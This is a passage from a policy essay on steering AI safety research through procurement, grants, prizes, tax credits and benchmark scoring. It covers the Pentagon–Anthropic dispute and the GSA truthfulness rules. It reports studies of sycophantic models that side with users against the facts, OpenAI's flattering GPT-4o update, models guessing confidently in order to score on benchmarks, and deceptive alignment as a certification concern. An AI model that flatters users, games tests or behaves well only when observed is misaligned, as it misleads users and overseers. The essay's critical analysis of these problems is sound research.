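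Hickok's other criticisms concern enforcement. Vendors evaluate themselves, often on benchmarks that the AI industry wrote and that developers can train their models to pass. Users report bad outputs to the vendor, which has little reason to publicise them. Agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, but can otherwise wait until they extend them, so xAI's 18-month agreement from September 2025 could run until March 2027 without the terms. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok replies that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after the model had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and text questioning the Holocaust's death toll. Vendors have little reason to spend money on complying with a rule if they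 see that agencies don't enforce it in a case like this.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a separate dispute, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove usage limits that the company considered necessary for safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing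 surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few days later.

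Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in the company's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under one of the laws. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

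On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. One of the three judges dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws, but the courts differed sharply in how far they trusted the government's account of the risk.

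Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Anthropic's lawyer answered at the appeal hearing that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

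The dispute is evidence of how far a buyer can steer AI through purchasing. Ordinary bargaining over a fairly small contract removed most of Anthropic's restrictions, but the threat of losing all federal business, and the business of military contractors as well, didn't remove the last two. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could get what it wanted elsewhere. A buyer with other vendors to choose from can change which systems it uses without changing what any one developer is willing to do.

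The dispute provides much less evidence about research. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A developer can delete a contract term in an afternoon, whereas improving a model's calibration takes engineers and experiments.

It may also have made vendors less candid. The truth-seeking rules depend on developers telling agencies where their models are unreliable, and Anthropic had argued in part that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a particular use. The Pentagon said its complaint was about control of military operations, and the court attributed the punishment to the company's public criticism. But another developer could still conclude that it is safer to say less about what its model can't do. GSA has shown more restraint in its civilian contracts. After the first round of comments, it removed a provision from an early draft of its clause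 that would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

### How much of the market the government represents

The government's direct spending on the leading models looks tiny beside what other customers pay. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. So the contract would have provided at most 1.8% of revenue in the quarter when Anthropic won it and about 0.15% a year later, a twelvefold drop in the government's leverage caused by the rapid growth of private demand.

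Other federal contracts bring in almost nothing. Hickok reports that OpenAI's first agreement with GSA cost $1, and that xAI charges $0.42 per agency for 18 months, so even a hundred agencies would pay it only $42. At these prices, the main penalties in the new rules would cost vendors very little. An agency can withhold payment, but only the small amount it owes. The order requires a vendor whose model breaks the rules to pay the cost of removing it, but GSA's clause caps this at 25% of the value of the affected order, or 25 cents on a $1 order.

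These figures understate federal demand, because agencies also get models through cloud companies and through contractors whose products include them. The Pentagon, for example, gets its version of Claude through Anthropic's partners. But the missing spending would have to be large for the government to provide even 1% of Anthropic's revenue. At the third-quarter rate, that would be $680 million a year, almost seven times the annual value of the Pentagon contract.

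Developers may value government customers for other reasons. A cheap agreement can lead to larger ones, and it gets federal employees used to a product. More than 70% of the staff at the Office of Personnel Management already use LLMs, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). Government approval may also reassure private buyers. These benefits give agencies more influence than the prices suggest, but nobody has measured how much more.

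The government can hurt a developer far more by interfering with its other customers than by withdrawing its own purchases. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, many times what the Pentagon had agreed to pay. A hospital or charitable foundation that wants better-calibrated AI doesn't have this power, because it comes from the government's authority over contractors. The California court found that the ban on all business with Anthropic went beyond what the law allows.

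### When a small buyer can still matter

A buyer that provides 0.15% of a developer's revenue can still affect every user if the developer finds it easiest to meet the buyer's rule in the model it sells to everyone. Whether the developer does so depends on what the change costs and what other customers think of it.

Suppose a federal contract is worth $100 million a year and the developer earns $68 billion a year from other customers (four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue). Meeting a calibration rule would cost $5 million in engineering, and maintaining a separate version for the government would cost another $15 million a year. Both costs are invented for illustration, and the table excludes the cost of serving customers.

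| Developer's choice | First-year result |
|---|---|
| Change the model for everyone, no effect on other sales | +$95 million |
| Change the model for everyone, lose 0.2% of other sales | −$41 million |
| Make a separate government version | +$80 million |
| Decline the contract | 0 |

If other customers don't mind the change, the developer makes it for everyone, and a very small buyer has improved the general model. But if the change would lose more than $15 million in other sales, or about 0.02% of the total, the developer earns more by making a separate version. If better calibration would bring in more than $5 million of extra sales from other customers, the developer should make the change without any contract. With these numbers, the government's rule improves the general model only when the effect on other sales is between a loss of $15 million and a gain of $5 million, which is a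 narrow range compared with $68 billion of sales. The range may be somewhat wider in practice, because developers can't predict sales that precisely and might use the rule to settle a close decision.

Developers may make separate versions for the government. Anthropic has offered "Claude Gov" models to national security customers since March 2025, with fewer usage restrictions than its commercial product. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model instead, the model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An even easier way to meet a rule about uncertainty is to add an instruction to the text that the government's copy reads before each conversation. This might satisfy a contracting officer, but it would leave the underlying model unchanged and have no effect for other customers.

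Rules that affect training are therefore more likely to benefit other users than rules a vendor can meet by giving the model an instruction. An agency could encourage vendors to train for calibration by testing it on thousands of unpublished questions, assuming an instruction alone wouldn't be enough to pass. GSA's clause already allows such tests. If GSA also published the results, hospitals and companies could use them to choose their own systems, much as appliance buyers used energy labels. The government's small share of sales would then matter less.

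US agencies have also been reluctant to share government data, the resource that seems to have helped Chinese facial recognition companies most. The Energy Department tells its officials to write contracts that bar vendors from training commercial products on its data without explicit permission. There are good reasons for this, including privacy and security, but an agency could grant permission in exchange for calibration work that a $1 contract would not pay for.

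## Grants, prizes and subsidies for AI safety research

A government that provides a fraction of 1% of a developer's revenue has little influence as a customer, but it can pay for research directly. Grants can go to universities and non-profit groups as well as developers, and can support work that no customer has asked for. Most researchers already have a subject, so a funder has to offer enough to make them change it, and then find out whether they would have done the new work without the money.

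### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own topics, but also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Scientists were more likely to apply for this money when the topic was close to their earlier work, and when the NIH offered more. By comparing the two effects, Myers estimated how much extra funding makes up for a given distance between a scientist's past work and the new topic.

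Redirecting scientists is expensive. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small change, takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The response also comes mostly from people who are already doing similar work. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Vaccine makers responded similarly when demand rose, by testing candidates they had already developed and shelved.

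Targeted calls can still be worth the money. Myers's 2018 draft put the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about the same level. In the published version, Myers finds that the higher productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the extra cost.

Switching research topics may cost less in AI than in biology. Someone who trains language models can start work on calibration with the same computers and much of the same code, whereas a biologist may need new equipment and staff. AI assistants may also make an unfamiliar field easier to enter. But AI researchers can take well-paid jobs with developers, so a grant has to draw them away from those jobs as well as from subjects they already know.

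### Specified topics and open calls

The wording of a call for proposals also affects what a funder gets. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of research award that the US Air Force gave to small companies. The traditional kind specified the product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

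Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. A company just above the cutoff is probably much like one just below it, so later differences between them are good evidence of the award's effect. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. The table shows how winning an open award changed a company's chances of later success.

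| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 17% | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12 points |
| Any patent | 11% | +8.9 points |
| Highly original patent | 4% | +7 points |

Winning a specified award improved none of these outcomes and only made a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Specified awards had no effect on these outcomes before 2018 either, so the result isn't simply due to open competitions drawing away the good ideas.

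Open calls attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, and these companies might have done well under any rules. However, the difference remained when Howell and colleagues adjusted for company age, size and technology. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, their article in Microeconomic Insights, reports that it also remained among the 507 companies that applied to both kinds of competition. They also used software to measure how varied the proposals on each specified topic were, as a sign of how loosely the topic was worded. Awards on the more loosely worded topics led to more patenting.

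A call for better calibration would fall between the two kinds because it names a property but leaves the method open. It is much less specific than a request for a particular coating. The results suggest that an alignment funder should describe the problem and let applicants choose the approach. Acemoglu, citing an earlier version of the study, draws a similar lesson and adds that industrial policy has worked best when it supported broad sectors, such as heavy industry in South Korea.

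The Air Force results don't show that a fully open call would help with alignment. The Air Force could use many kinds of technology, and it encouraged companies to adapt products they were already developing for private customers. An alignment funder that did the same might mostly pay for products AI companies already planned to sell. Companies also had reason to treat the award as a first step, because the military is an enormous customer and might buy the finished product. The defence company Anduril won its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. Few alignment funders can offer comparable follow-on contracts.

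### Whether public money displaces private research

A grant achieves little if a company would have paid for the same work itself. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested for this using data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make public and private research spending rise together even if neither caused the other. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, since military budgets depend less on an industry's commercial prospects.

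In a 2019 working paper, Moretti and colleagues report that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or company led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

These percentages apply to very different sums. If companies in an industry spend $100 million on research and the government spends $10 million, an extra $1 million of public money would bring in $5 to $6 million of private money. Public funding of alignment research is so small beside AI companies' budgets that the same arithmetic would predict an implausibly large increase in private spending, so the estimate can't be carried over directly. The study also measures an industry's total research, whatever its subject. Public grants for AI safety could increase private AI research while most of the new private money went to capability.

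### What AI safety funders have tried

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and funds research on their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Other governments, charities and AI companies have joined since, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which works out at about £450,000 each. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

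The call was fairly open and sought people from fields such as economics, learning theory and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, partly for work on how models judge the reliability of information, which is close to calibration. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study rules and incentives and will apply that work to AI systems. Myers's results suggest that projects like theirs are the cheapest to attract, because the researchers can keep using familiar methods. They also make it more likely that some grantees would have done similar work without the grant.

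So far the institute has mainly reported applications, grants and pounds, which show that many researchers want the money. The projects are too recent for much evidence of results. The institute could compare the later work of the 60 applicants it funded with that of the 41 it shortlisted but turned down, much as Howell and colleagues did. The groups are small, but the comparison would show whether the unsuccessful applicants did alignment research anyway. Another of the institute's schemes, the Challenge Fund, gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money (UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*), though applicants have an obvious reason to say that theirs wouldn't.

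The Alignment Project's future is uncertain. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that a second round would open in the summer. According to the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An academic considering a change of subject needs several years of support, which a single round of grants doesn't guarantee.

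Philanthropists can commit larger sums, and do it faster. In July 2026 the alignment research group Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder. The grant is several times the Alignment Project's budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment and to test the results in experiments. It will pay well above the usual non-profit salary but won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Anthropic, one of those companies, had revenue averaging about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, more than the entire grant.

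Since established researchers are expensive to move, funders can also support people who haven't yet chosen a subject. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), Coefficient Giving recalls that a shortage of talent held back its early AI safety grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which it now counts among its most important grantees. Coefficient Giving picked this example knowing how it turned out, so it is weak evidence of the average return on such grants.

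AI companies also run grant programmes. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service, to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights. Its list of suggested topics is deliberately incomplete. Credits cost the company less than cash and bring researchers to its product, but researchers can't use them to pay salaries.

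### Paying for milestones

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a proposal from the German economic research institute ZEW, would have the European Union pay for results instead of effort, as an advance market commitment does. The EU would publish a series of safety milestones, each with a fixed reward for the first developer to reach it. The proposal's example of a measure is how often a model's statements are correct when the user has explicitly asked for factual accuracy.

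Rehse and colleagues also hope the scheme will make safety research more predictable. Investors put billions into larger models partly because developers could show that performance rose steadily with computing power and data. A developer that found a similarly steady way to improve safety could expect to earn repeated rewards.

One objection is that developers will train for the test. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a safety test that looks for forbidden words, which a developer could pass by removing the words and leaving the harmful content. They propose having many independent testers attack each model in different ways, so developers have no fixed set of questions to prepare for. A model could also score well on safety by refusing to answer anything, so they would also require competitive performance, measured by blind public comparisons between models.

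Varied tests make cheating harder, but general progress can still look like progress on safety. A model that always states 95% confidence but gets 70% of its answers right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If its developer trains a larger model that knows more and gets 85% right, still at 95% confidence, the gap falls to 10 points without any work on calibration. A milestone set at 10 points would reward the developer for scaling up. A funder could avoid this by choosing harder questions for better models, so that each model gets about 70% right, and comparing the gaps on those questions.

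The EU would also have to decide how much to pay. Rehse and colleagues suggest asking a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. To discourage exaggeration, the survey would also ask what they would pay for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Each developer would then be offered processors at the price named by another developer that gave a similar answer about the reward. A developer that exaggerated would be matched with developers whose plans really are expensive. Those developers presumably value processors more, so the one that exaggerated would be offered a higher price.

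This might work with hundreds of respondents. But only a few companies can train a leading model, so each answer could noticeably change the reward, and a worse price on some processors is a small penalty compared with a large prize. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might collude. When in doubt, they would set rewards too high, because they think underinvestment in safety is the greater danger. That makes the EU more likely to pay for something developers were about to achieve anyway, especially since models improve quickly.

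### Tax credits and awards

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a broader set of rewards for the United States, where new restrictions on AI companies have little political support. The main one is a tax credit for safety research. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing drugs for rare diseases and preceded the approval of hundreds of such drugs. Drug companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same kind of incentive, and points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

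It is much harder for a tax official to check whether research counts as safety research than whether a disease is rare, because the same work often improves capability. Arbel calls this the most serious objection. Arbel proposes requiring audits and argues that companies would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy to capability research, since they already have strong reasons to invest in it. But a company can also collect the credit by relabeling work it is already doing, without changing its research.

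The credit could be expensive even if a company claims it honestly. If the company already spends $100 million a year on qualifying research, a 20% credit costs the government $20 million for work the company already does. If the credit leads the company to spend another $10 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of new research. A credit limited to spending above the company's past level would cost $2 million, but it would also give the company more reason to relabel other work as qualifying research.

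Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price, for using AI services with a safety certificate. This is closer to using market demand to steer research, and it would reach foreign developers who want American customers. The proposed certificate covers robustness to malicious inputs, which evaluators can test at least in part, and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. Deceptive alignment is very hard to detect with an outside test, so certifying resistance to it could give buyers false confidence. Arbel accepts that nobody has a full set of criteria yet, and would start with simple ones and revise them every six or twelve months.

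Finally, Arbel wants the government to reward safety with prestige, through a presidential medal and a public leaderboard. The precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which carries no prize money. An analysis commissioned by the agency that runs the award put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. A ratio that large depends on assuming that companies wouldn't have made the same improvements without the award. Developers can also train for a leaderboard as they can for any other benchmark, which weakens Arbel's argument that prestige is hard to game.

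### Cheaper computing for competing developers

Governments and cloud companies can also help AI developers by making computing cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a model to ask when this would make a disaster less likely. Two developers compete for a prize. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts both. In simplified notation:

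performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

B and A measure how good the developer is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly results improve with more computing. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

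Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy lets each developer double its computing for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety improve by 19%, and a 90% chance of safety rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen by 16% and the chance falls to 88.3%, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for the gain in capability. Developers may also change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues find that the rule still holds. With identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example.

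Subsidising only one of the two developers has a different effect, because it changes the competition between them. When θ is fairly high, a developer with a comfortable lead can spend more on safety. Subsidising the weaker developer removes that lead, and both then cut corners to stay competitive. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the stronger developer is safer in this case, although at still higher values of θ no subsidy at all is best. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a widening gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. If either developer could cause a disaster, it is then safer to help the weaker one catch up.

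A very large subsidy to one developer brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because its rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can devote its cheap computing to safety. A small subsidy to the same developer can raise the chance of a disaster. The result for large subsidies assumes that winning is worth the same however capable the winner's system is. If a better system earned more, the developer would have a reason to keep improving performance after its rival had fallen behind.

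In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer often backfires. If one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidising it can lead its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up. Subsidising the less cautious developer relieves that pressure, and the more cautious one keeps most of its safety spending anyway. If the developers instead disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder is reliably better only when the disagreement is large and the winner alone can cause a disaster.

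Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model exactly, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values and checked whether each claim held. The model has a single round of competition, and developers can't enter or leave. Nobody has measured θ well, and it probably differs between properties. The results are therefore more useful as a warning against intuitive choices than as a guide to which company to support.

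They also apply only to computing that a developer can use as it likes. The Alignment Project's cloud credits go to researchers, most of whom aren't competing to build the most capable system. Requiring a developer to use credits for safety is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the developer can replace its own safety computing with the credits and use the freed computing to improve performance.

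Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low, or even negative, where only safe products sell. Their example is self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast but unsafe one. Demand could therefore affect whether a computing subsidy helps. If buyers could recognise a badly calibrated system and refused to pay for it, developers would gain less from spending the extra computing on capability alone.

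## What users, business customers and benchmarks reward in chat assistants

Steering AI research through demand works only if enough customers want careful, well-calibrated assistants. Developers learn what customers want from user ratings, company purchases and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Any of these can reward the wrong behaviour. Users may prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and most tests give more marks for a lucky guess than for an honest "I don't know".

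### Agreeable answers

An AI system is sycophantic when it flatters users or takes their side more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is and whether people like it. When given requests for personal advice, the 11 models they tested endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Their material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these people were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

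The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the sycophantic replies and those who got the critical ones.

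| Rating | Written dispute (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the system's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The other written experiment, with 801 people, gave similar results. Half of its participants were told that a person had written the reply. People thought less of the same reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

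These results count against the expectation that users will reward honesty, but the study compared two extremes. According to their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone could prefer the flattering version to the condemning one and still like a balanced one best. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

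The experiments also asked people what they intended to do, right after a single conversation. The difference in the live chat was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and the experiments didn't check whether participants came back or would have paid. A user who loses a friend after following the chatbot's advice might later think less of the chatbot.

A more lasting problem is that participants didn't recognise the flattery, and called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Air conditioner buyers seem to have responded to running costs once these appeared on labels. Labels might similarly help chatbot users who would rather have honest advice, but they wouldn't help with those who know they are being flattered and enjoy it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require sycophancy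 tests before release.

### Expressions of doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

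The system's expressions of doubt helped the users in this experiment and made them trust it less. Less trust is the right response to an uncertain answer. But a developer that judges its product by how much users trust it would count the change as a failure.

Users can also mistake length for accuracy. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This complicates the case for deliberation, because if users reward long explanations whether or not the reasoning helped, a developer can satisfy them by making its model's answers longer.

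### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a chat assistant on user approval can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

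OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed, among other things, how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

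Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users like the new version. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

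This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for the user trial or for the weight of the thumbs-up signal. Still, it is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results and involves a real product. User feedback was also among the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. People may therefore approve of one flattering reply but dislike an assistant that flatters them all the time, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments couldn't show.

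What users say they want depends partly on how the developer asks. Persuading a developer to survey users a month after they took its model's advice might improve the model's honesty as much as persuading users to want something else. It would also cost far less than using a purchasing rule to outbid hundreds of millions of people.

### Why guessing pays on most benchmarks

Benchmarks influence developers more directly than most customers do, because developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the one they release. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to state falsehoods confidently.

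Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from anything else it has learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

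Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. A model that is 30% sure of a birthday, for example, averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets none by admitting its doubt. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

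Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the rule. The test designer picks a confidence level t, below which the model should decline to answer, and sets the penalty at t/(1−t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then loses 0.6 points on average by guessing, because it has a 60% chance of gaining one point and a 40% chance of losing three. At 90% it gains 0.6 points on average. At 75% the expected gain and loss cancel out, so guessing raises the average score only above that level. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

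A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. The researchers gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers before and after the safeguard. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the scores the paper reports.

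| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard greatly reduced every model's errors but also lowered its accuracy score. It lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 30. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that trade, but a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the researchers told the models that a wrong answer would lose them a point, the safeguard raised all four scores. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is strong evidence that they were overconfident, because they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

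The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples suggests that developers have some freedom to release models that score lower. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is slightly less accurate on these same questions than the older o4-mini, because it often declines to answer. It also makes far fewer errors. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which chooses its own training rewards, so attributing overconfidence to benchmarks is convenient for the company. Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them, so a model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty may still guess in ordinary conversation.

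The remedy does little to encourage clarification-seeking. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as a way of declining to answer, so a good question scores zero, just like "I don't know". A benchmark for clarification-seeking would have to supply the missing information and grade how the model used it.

### Tests that subtract for wrong answers

Some benchmarks in use in 2026 penalise errors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at launch, but only slightly above 0, which means it was wrong almost as often as it was right.

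Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis later recorded a score of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the original questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54.

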